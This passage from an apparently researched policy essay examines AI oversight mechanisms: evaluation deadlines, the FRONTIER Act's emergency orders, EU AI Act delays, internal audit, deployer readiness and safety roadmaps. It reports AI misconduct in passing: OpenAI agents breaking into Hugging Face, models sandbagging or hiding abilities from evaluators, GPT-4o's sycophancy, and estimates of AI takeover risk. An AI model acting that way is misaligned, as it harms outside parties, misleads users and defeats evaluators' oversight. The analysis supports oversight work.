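The effect of that last rule depends on how busy CAISI is. Suppose it can evaluate one model at a time, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If four developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes one in time, and the other three can go on sale without a completed evaluation. A single 45-day extension would let it finish three. Without a deadline, CAISI would evaluate all four, but the last developer would wait four months. Developers could also choose to submit models at busy times.

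Khan objects that the scheme is weakest when the evaluator is most overloaded, and recommends more funding or a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also sees some value in keeping a single government office from deciding what companies may release. Publishing a bad result and leaving the developer liable for any harm may be enough for most risks, but not for the gravest ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

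An extension is the better default. It delays a developer by a few weeks, which is tolerable when the alternative is a mandatory test that nobody carries out. It also gives companies a reason to lobby for a well-funded CAISI, whereas under OpenAI's version they benefit from an underfunded one.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

OpenAI has since supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes a real power to stop a model. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the bill's mandatory independent audits in September 2026. That doesn't commit OpenAI to the rest of the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the bill's sponsors and shows that it went to committee on July 23. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress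 ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to give a licensed auditor access to unredacted records, systems and staff, including for models used only inside the company. The auditor would report at least every six months. If an official thought the developer had removed too much from the public version, the Commerce Department could read the original and decide, serving as the neutral arbiter that today's voluntary arrangements lack.

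An emergency order would work in stages:

1. An auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too close.
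3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on fresh findings. A developer can challenge a final order in court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison. These penalties are large enough to affect a release decision. The power also covers internal use, so it could have applied to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

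The Secretary's emergency power might not cover a model that fails a deception test. To justify an order, the Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of a disaster as large as the states' highest threshold for incident reports. A model that hid its abilities from evaluators is alarming partly because nobody yet knows what it could do, but that uncertainty would also make the finding hard to support. Outside an emergency, the auditor can only recommend corrections. The developer must state what it will do about them, and the auditor must give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill fines a developer for failing to respond. It doesn't clearly fine a developer for refusing to make the corrections, although later regulations might.

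A temporary hold would fill this gap. If an auditor reported a serious unexplained result, such as evidence of deliberate underperformance, the developer would have to wait perhaps 30 days while a second team repeated the test. The government would only have to show that an important safety result was in doubt, not that a catastrophe was close.

The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from arbitrary orders, but if the procedure proved too slow or its threshold too high, officials would have no other way to restrict a model for that reason.

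### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's November proposals

Anthropic has asked for the government to have stronger powers to stop deployments than OpenAI has proposed, though not consistently. In June 2026, it proposed a testing regime similar to the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed the tests. In October, a draft bill leaked that the company had circulated to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

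Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill had gone to a small number of congressional offices and left out some of what the company ultimately wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft offered as a template shows lawmakers what its author would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to revise it.

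A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The legislation would let the government block risky training and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

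The waiting period is the most original of these ideas because it would apply even if no one had found a fault. It would give evaluators time to look for faults, during which a regulator could not use a power that depends on finding one. But the regulator would have to decide when a model is "much stronger", and Khan points out that no agreed measure exists of how far AI is speeding up its own development. An imperfect trigger, such as the computing power used in training, may be good enough to start with.

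*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

### Europe's postponed deadlines

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, before the institutions it needed were ready. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Companies were supposed to show compliance mainly by following technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering them. Several member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law.

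In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, a delay of 16 months, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of 12 months.

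The postponement rewarded companies that had not prepared, and it makes the new dates less believable. Still, without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, and regulators would have had little basis for correcting them. The standards probably would not have arrived sooner without a legal deadline.

Duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began on schedule in August 2025. Experts drafted a supporting code of practice in under a year, finishing about two months late but before the duties began. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and orders to restrict or withdraw a model. Europe therefore already has a version of the stopping power that Congress is debating. It avoided a second delay by accepting a code, which is quicker to write and revise than a formal standard.

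Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a licensed auditor would begin a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on work, so no audit would be required before someone was qualified to perform it. But an administration hostile to the law could delay the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. A latest start date, like the one the Commission first proposed, would prevent that.

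### The case against early mandates

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) sees a risk of this in Amodei's proposals, because Anthropic leads the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. A leader could gain from rules that keep its rivals behind. Capture can also happen without bad faith. Frontier companies employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models, so a regulator that needs help will probably ask those companies.

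Requirements can also keep out newcomers. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth on the way into the frontier tier, with the price still unknown. High thresholds reduce this problem. For example, the FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties apply only to companies that spend billions. Secret rules make the problem worse, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers complained about the unpublished White House framework.

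The major developers disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release, which is hard to reconcile with a single industry plan. Capture through the design of tests is less visible and more worrying. Khan argues that whoever designs the measurements decides what counts as dangerous, even under a neutral statute. If developers helped write a deception test that their current models happened to pass, the law would give that test official standing. Khan proposes published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say over the text. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could also do the assessments itself, so that evaluators would not depend on the companies for fees.

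Early laws may also preserve weak methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A statute that named today's best test might still require it after models had learned to beat it. This is a strong argument against writing specific tests into statutes, but a weaker one against requiring assessment. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would require the government to revoke an auditor's licence if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete.

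Conflict between state and federal law is the most immediate danger. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The three state laws are already similar, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, so the patchwork is less of a burden than it sounds. A badly timed federal law could leave less protection than the states provide now. Khan gives this warning about OpenAI's blueprint, and it also seems to apply to the FRONTIER Act. The bill does not delay its limits on state law, but it would give developers up to a year to publish federal frameworks. The limits cover state laws that impose "new" obligations, and courts might have to decide whether that includes SB 53. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping state duties in force until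 the matching federal ones begin.

### Law as a source of evidence

Supporters of early but light laws reply that lawmakers who wait for better evidence may be waiting for something nobody has a duty to produce. Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify" in their advice to California. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too soon can entrench poor policies, while acting too late leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies a way to check it. Lawmakers can then write stricter rules with better information.

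A duty to disclose test results answers much of the worry about weak methods, because it doesn't commit regulators to any particular test. Comparing several developers' results may also show which tests are worth requiring. Disclosure can start quickly because companies already publish frameworks that a legislature can use as a model.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation observed that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law sets up no systematic checks. Governor Newsom, who signed it, said that it "does a little, not enough". The law's narrow definition of an incident also limits what the state can learn, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

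A legislature could enact whistleblower protection and a safe harbour for good-faith researchers now, because neither requires a test for deception. Protecting whistleblowers early would also make companies' disclosures more trustworthy, because a company is less likely to leave out a bad result if the engineer who found it can safely report the omission.

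## Whether anyone can act on a safety finding

Most bad test results reach someone inside the organisation that ran the test long before they reach a regulator. The organisation therefore needs a named person of its own with the authority, time, information and means to change a decision in response. Any one of these can be missing even when the others are in place.

- **Authority** is the right to hold, narrow or reverse a deployment without first winning over the people who want it.
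- **Time** means that the finding arrives early enough to affect the decision, and that the person has hours free to deal with it. If a result takes two weeks to check and the launch is on Friday, somebody needs the right to delay the launch while the checking goes on.
- **Information** means that the result reaches this person with enough context to judge how serious it is. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, had an alert two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but misjudged it.
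- **Means** are the practical alternatives, such as an earlier model to go back to, engineers who are free to work on a repair, or a manual procedure that a hospital can use while a system is off.

Making one person responsible for acting on a safety finding helps, because when everyone at a launch meeting shares that duty, it is easy for nobody to do it. That person also needs a deputy to act when they are away.

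### Why it is hard to pause

By 2023, a common plan for aligning advanced AI was for a developer to use each generation of models to help align the next, and to stop if the next one looked too dangerous. Some people in AI safety argued at the time that a developer could fail to stop even if every technical step worked.

They argued, in part, that the signs of danger may be subtle and that people are slow to notice things that would force them to abandon a major plan. A pause also leaves researchers without work. Their manager can tell them to do nothing, which is demoralising, or let them choose their own projects, which may continue the research that caused the worry. Inventing new tasks for them takes up attention that the manager needs for the dangerous model. Employees who fear for their jobs will press for a restart, and those who disagree with the pause can take what they know to a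 competitor.

This argument relied on management experience and comparisons with hospitals and biology laboratories, not on data from AI companies. Even so, a developer can, with little effort, write a plan for what each team will do during a pause. People will find it easier to order a pause if they know the company can get through one.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update is a useful test of the definition because OpenAI described its own decision in some detail. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers,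 and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Before the launch, the evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop launches. It had no deployment test for sycophancy. The testers who felt something was off did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

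OpenAI clearly had the authority to delay the update and excellent means to act once problems appeared. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was weaker on information, because it had no rule for how much weight to give testers' vague doubts against favourable numbers.

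Being able to undo a launch within a day helps, but it can't reverse the effects of conversations people have already had. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Restoring an old version also comes too late if a model causes harm during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would formally treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and would act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

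For alignment research, the most important change is that a bad deception result can now stop a launch, at least on paper. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision in April, who would make the next one, or how strong a tester's doubts must be to stop a launch. Letting any tester's discomfort block a release would be unworkable. A better rule might let the head of testing impose a short delay and require anyone who overrules that person to explain why in writing. Someone outside the launch team could then check the reasons.

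### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to its board rather than to the managers they examine. The profession dates from the 1930s and is now standard at banks and publicly listed companies. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that existing checks on AI developers went beyond narrow technical questions to cover how each company governs risk as a whole.

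Under the internal audit proposal, a chief audit executive plans reviews, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves the plan. The auditors also report their findings to the board, so a product manager can't quietly cancel a review of the launch process. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, though it doesn't specify the form.

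A safety team might build a deception detector, run it and investigate its alarms. An internal audit team would check that the detector ran on the model the company released, that a serious alarm reached the person who could hold the release, and that staff carried out that person's decision. Gomez and colleagues describe auditors who are separate from both the safety team and product teams. Safety staff design many of the controls that auditors review, so an engineer who moves from safety to audit should wait before reviewing those controls.

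Audits can cover three levels of a company's safety work:

| Level | What auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | What they miss if they check nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether tests and filters are reliable | Quickly | Theft of the model's weights |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | At a moderate pace | How dangerous the model itself is |
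| Governance | Who makes decisions, how concerns reach them, and whether managers keep safety commitments | Slowly | Technical controls that fail in practice |

Governance audits are the cheapest of the three and come closest to testing whether anyone can act on a finding, but they can mislead if auditors look only at documents. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it left known software flaws unrepaired, and attackers used them. Auditors therefore need interviews and incident records as well as policies. They could, for example, pick five past alarms and follow each from the detector to the final decision.

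Audits can be too slow to keep up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major releases, so three could pass between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half that gap. They suggest annual reviews for stable matters such as who holds which powers, more frequent reviews for fast-changing risks, and automated checks for controls such as logging. An automated check could confirm before every launch that the responsible officer had signed off each serious alarm, although someone would have to audit the checking software too.

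A developer can employ its own auditors, hire a firm or combine the two. Employees can review the most sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust the employees' conclusions. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an in-house chief audit executive who brings in specialists. A young company could start by hiring a firm, as the British bank Monzo did before moving most of the work in-house between 2018 and 2024.

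Internal auditors can tell a board that managers ignore alarms, but they can't make the directors act. This is a particular worry at companies whose founders dominate the board. Outside evaluators who take their concerns to the board, and the board committees promised under the White House accord, depend on the same directors to act.

### What a deployer needs

A hospital or school that uses somebody else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can switch the system off, restrict its use, or have a qualified person review each result before anyone relies on it. In 2026, Legara and colleagues published Institutional Alignment Readiness, a five-dimension framework for checking before a rollout whether an institution could do these things with a particular system.

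| Dimension | Signs that the institution is ready | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | A documented route to approval, someone with authority to choose between full use, a pilot and no use, and trained operators | A working system waits for approval or misses its start date |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Data that represent the people the system will serve, with rules for sharing and deleting them | The rollout stalls because data are missing or arrive too slowly |
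| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers, clear authority to override the system, and somewhere to refer difficult cases | Human review becomes a formality |
| Fiscal sustainability | A budget for maintenance and retraining after the pilot | The system can't continue once the project money runs out |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for using the data, consent procedures, and a way to contest results | Legal questions delay or suspend the system |

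Only the first and third rows deal directly with who may act, but the others affect whether that person has any good options. For instance, a reviewer may know that a model needs retraining but have no budget for it.

Instead of scoring a system, assessors using the framework place it at one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. Legara and colleagues want technical staff, compliance experts, frontline workers and an outside reviewer to make this judgement together before a pilot, and to revisit it at each later stage. Where no single person has authority over deployment, they would send unresolved problems to a governance committee. They also suggest assessing whether the supplier can maintain the system, support audits and respond to incidents, which matters because a deployer may depend on the supplier for any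 repair.

### Two school projects

The three researchers work at the Philippine Department of Education's AI research centre and developed the framework from two projects in a large public school system. One project estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, to help staff identify children who may need a referral. After an initial school visit, the team had an early model within the first two months. Extending data collection to more schools took more than six months longer, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites and work around the school calendar. The system has since reached roughly a dozen schools and is somewhere between internal validation and a limited pilot.

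Better accuracy would not have got the team into those schools any sooner, and it wouldn't provide staff to help the children the system flags. If the system flags 500 children and health staff can see ten a week, the last child would wait 50 weeks, which is longer than a school year.

The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud and speaking, to find early signs of learning difficulties. The team switched to it from a different project because the data for that one were not available. Before a broader rollout, internal reviewers asked for limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, and safeguards against stigmatising labels. They also wanted referral routes, consent procedures, and a plan for keeping the project going when leaders changed. The order of this work mattered because the rules on consent and data determined which staff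 could legally see, and therefore review, the scores.

These cases are good evidence that a promising system can stall for institutional reasons. They can't show how often this happens, or whether systems that pass the assessment do better than those that fail it. Legara and colleagues derived the framework's five dimensions from the same cases, so the cases can't independently test it. The researchers call for independent teams to try it in other countries and sectors. They also describe each dimension as independently necessary, but two projects with several overlapping problems can't establish that. Neither project involved a frontier model or an alignment technique, so the cases apply to AI safety only by analogy.

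### The repair backlog

Software security is a larger example of findings arriving faster than people can act on them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model and other Claude models to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and tracks these reports in a public ledger.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a review of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. As of November 2, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since early September, but only 15 more flaws had been marked fixed.

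The ledger undercounts repairs. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, which is about 12%, compared with 4% in the ledger. According to Cornelißen (2026), the dashboard's count is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Many of the reports are recent, so the rate should rise as maintainers work through them.

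A shortage of people limits both the checking and the reporting of software flaws. Somebody should check that a flaw is real before it is reported. By November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" the findings. Anthropic has also not reported some of the confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to do so.

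Maintainers are the other bottleneck, and unchecked reports add to their work. Nearly 5,000 such reports went to projects that had asked to receive every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted as published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine were still awaiting assessment. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. A lot of effort can therefore be wasted even when most findings are valid.

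Careful checking seems to help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project verifies each flaw before reporting it and supplies evidence. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. He has a stake in the comparison, and a small project can choose easier targets, but the difference is large.

Companies that own the affected code also appear to move faster. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies can assign paid engineers to repairs and decide when to release the fixes. This fits the idea that having the authority and means to fix flaws matters as much as finding them, although nobody outside these companies knows how many flaws they have left unrepaired.

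As part of Anthropic's response to the backlog, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before the company publishes an unfixed flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies to reports made on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic's reason is that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for less time. But shorter deadlines don't give volunteer maintainers more time to work on fixes. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and says it will supply draft patches where possible and agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports.

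Misaligned behaviour could be harder to fix than software flaws, because engineers usually know what a repaired program should do, whereas perhaps nobody knows how to remove a model's tendency to deceive. However, an AI developer can run fewer agents until its staff catch up with the alarms, while an open-source maintainer can't control how many reports arrive.

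## Why research roadmaps leave institutions out

Six plans from 2024 to 2026 support only part of the common complaint that AI safety roadmaps list techniques and leave out the institutions that would have to use them.

- Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published a checklist in 2024 of what a developer would need to do before, during and after the arrival of AI that can do any remote job.
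- Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI).
- The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) sets out the priorities of the British government's AI safety researchers.
- Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much institutional support they can count on.
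- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev.
- The AI 2040 alignment roadmap (2026) is a rough draft that accompanies a scenario by the AI Futures Project. It is for a company one to twelve months ahead of its rivals.

In the table, "goal" means that a plan includes work on a condition, "noted" means that it mentions the condition but includes no work on it, and "assumed" means that it takes the condition for granted. The entries for Google DeepMind and Greenblatt are based on abstracts.

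| Roadmap | Audit capacity | Access | Independence | Incident reporting | Legal authority | Capacity to act | Owner, date or dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman's checklist | Noted | Noted | Goal | — | Noted | Goal | Owners inside Anthropic, steps tied to AI capability |
| Shah and colleagues | — | Noted | Noted | — | Outside scope | — | None |
| AI Security Institute | Noted | Noted | Noted | — | Noted | Goal | None |
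| Greenblatt | — | — | — | — | Assumed | Assumed | Choice of plan depends on support |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Goal | Goal | Noted | Goal | Outside scope | Goal | Broad owners, no dates |
| AI 2040 alignment roadmap | — | — | — | — | Noted | Assumed | Steps tied to AI capability |

Every plan mentions institutions, and the Singapore Consensus sets research goals for four of the six conditions. Incident reporting appears in only one plan. A topic's absence from the AI Security Institute's plan is weak evidence that the institute isn't working on it, because the institute calls its lists of objectives samples and keeps some of its work secret.

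The plans have much less detail on who will meet institutional conditions and when. None of the six gives a calendar date for meeting one, and only Bowman's checklist assigns such work to particular teams. Anthropic's later Frontier Safety Roadmap did include dated policy goals alongside its technical ones.

### Silence, limits of scope and assumptions

A roadmap may leave out institutional conditions for several reasons. Shah and colleagues tell readers roughly what their plan omits. They write that technical work is "only half of the picture" and that effective governance should complement it. They also exclude what they call structural risks, which are harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented. A developer can do little about such risks alone, they argue, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions.

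The Singapore Consensus also sets an explicit limit on its scope by excluding AI policy research. It still calls for research on secure access for outside auditors, shared incident reporting, how audit results can reliably affect decisions, and even the processes inside organisations that lead to missing or inadequate safeguards. The limit mainly affects how it frames this work. For example, it proposes building secure infrastructure through which outside authorities could learn about powerful internal models, but leaves it to others to decide who should have the right to that information.

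The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), combined earlier agendas, including those of the AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it could easily have inherited their gaps. The 2026 edition has a wider scope. It gives society's ability to withstand failures its own section, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

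Assumptions are easier to overlook than declared limits. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap includes a pause, during which the leading company uses up most of its lead on safety work before it lets AI systems manage further AI development. The roadmap assumes that the company's leaders are willing to slow down for several months while competitors catch up. It warns that companies will probably do something much less reasonable, so it should not be read as a forecast. Still, the technical steps that follow the pause are useful only if somebody orders the pause.

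Greenblatt's estimates show how much can depend on such an assumption. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which has the most institutional support, and 75% under Plan E, which has almost no dedicated safety effort. The plans differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of institutions alone. Greenblatt nevertheless recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where support is limited, which is reasonable for someone who expects little support.

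Bowman's checklist is the oldest of the six and one of the most explicit about institutions. Bowman thought the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't address directly was the lack of widely trusted outside bodies to judge developers' safety claims. The checklist also includes a test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears about AGI, for Anthropic's safety policy. Suppose another developer adopted the policy and put someone in charge of it who thought the dangers were nonsense. The policy passes if that developer would still behave safely, or at least fail very visibly. Bowman found it hard to see how the policy could pass unless the company's board committed to defer to outside bodies.

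### How little researchers publish on auditing

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied published research rather than research plans. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research.

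Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers had titles or abstracts containing words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The table shows some of the results. The counts divide credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
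| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |

Commercial motives can't fully explain the shortage of research on auditing, because universities publish about as little on it as companies do. The other rows fit a commercial explanation better. Compared with universities, companies devote twice the share of their papers to accuracy, which customers notice, and about a third of the share to misinformation.

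Strauss and colleagues argue that academics can't study deployed systems properly because companies keep the necessary data, such as user logs and reports of failures, to themselves. If so, one reason for the lack of research is a missing institution (access for outsiders). The lack of access explains the shortage of studies of real use better than it explains the shortage of papers on auditing standards, which academics can write without a company's logs.

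The counts have other limits. A keyword search misses papers that use different words, and a paper on medical errors may not discuss who can switch a system off. The sample also leaves out specialist organisations such as METR and GovAI, which do a lot of the work on auditing and access, and it ends before the new laws and embedded assessments of 2026. The counts are good evidence that the best-known technical research centres published very little on auditing, but weak evidence that nobody was working on it.

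### Training and convenience

In his 2025 essay arguing that alignment isn't enough for safety, Casper attributes the emphasis on technical alignment partly to researchers' training. Most people in AI safety learned to solve well-defined technical problems, so they look for problems of that kind. Strauss and colleagues add that the field grew out of worries about existential risk, which focus on the model itself as the source of danger. Someone who holds that view will naturally try to fix the model.

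People with the same training and worries have nevertheless moved into governance. Steven Byrnes gave several examples in reply to Casper:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, left technical alignment for governance.
- METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, founded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
- The careers organisation 80,000 Hours steers people towards governance and outreach about as much as towards technical work, by Byrnes's guess.
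- The funder Open Philanthropy probably spends about as much on governance and outreach as on technical alignment, though Byrnes said he didn't know the ratio.

Casper answered that large parts of the community, including most people who work on interpretability, deception and the oversight of advanced AI, still act as though a technical solution would be enough. Byrnes called this circular, because a community defined as the people doing technical work will necessarily focus on technical work.

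Byrnes's examples are strong evidence that the field as a whole hasn't overlooked institutions, but weaker evidence that its roadmaps haven't. When researchers who care about governance move to separate organisations, the plans of the technical teams they leave may stay as narrow as before. So training could still affect what goes into a technical roadmap, even in a field with plenty of governance specialists.

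Casper's other explanation is that a technical framing suits AI companies. They acknowledge catastrophic risks but mostly present them as alignment problems, and solving those problems could bring the companies trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic governments. On this view, the companies benefit if the public fears the AI rather than the people who control it.

The incentive is real, but it is hard to show that it determined the contents of any particular plan. A company that benefits from a framing may also sincerely believe it, and a technical team would probably write a technical plan anyway. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, call for wider agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which concludes that technical solutions alone "will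 be far from sufficient". But a company gives up little by supporting a general statement. If Casper's explanation is right, companies should be more resistant to specific duties, such as letting an outsider block a release.

### Who pays and who benefits

Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) gives an economic explanation. Companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and include little about how organisations would respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha argues that companies underinvest in the capacity for a joint response because its benefits spread across society, while its costs fall on whoever slows down, narrows a deployment or keeps staff on standby.

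Suppose a shared incident-reporting system would cost $20 million and save each of six developers $10 million. Together they would gain a net $40 million, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $10 million. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay. A developer would have reason to pay alone for a safety technique that cost $20 million and made its own product worth $30 million more.

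Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the danger threshold was, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. Nobody knows where the corresponding threshold lies for AI.

Mengesha's argument also helps explain the lack of dates and named owners. A company that writes down exactly what would make it stop has less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. It may also set the trigger badly. Too many false alarms would create pressure to relax the rule, while a trigger that never goes off would let harm build up unnoticed.

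This explanation does not easily explain published alignment research, which also benefits competitors who paid nothing for it. The five companies in Strauss and colleagues' sample still had authors on 383 safety and reliability papers. Such papers can bring a company prestige, recruits and a better product, whereas a shared reporting system brings fewer private rewards. Companies may also be growing less willing to share their research. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They also cite reporting that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons.

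Competition also can't explain why the AI Security Institute's plan leaves institutions out, because the institute is a government body with no product to sell and no rivals to overtake. Mengesha credits leading companies with clear internal triggers, named decision-making bodies and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks required safeguards. Companies put these institutional commitments in their safety policies rather than their research roadmaps, so a search confined to roadmaps would miss them.

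### What funders can measure

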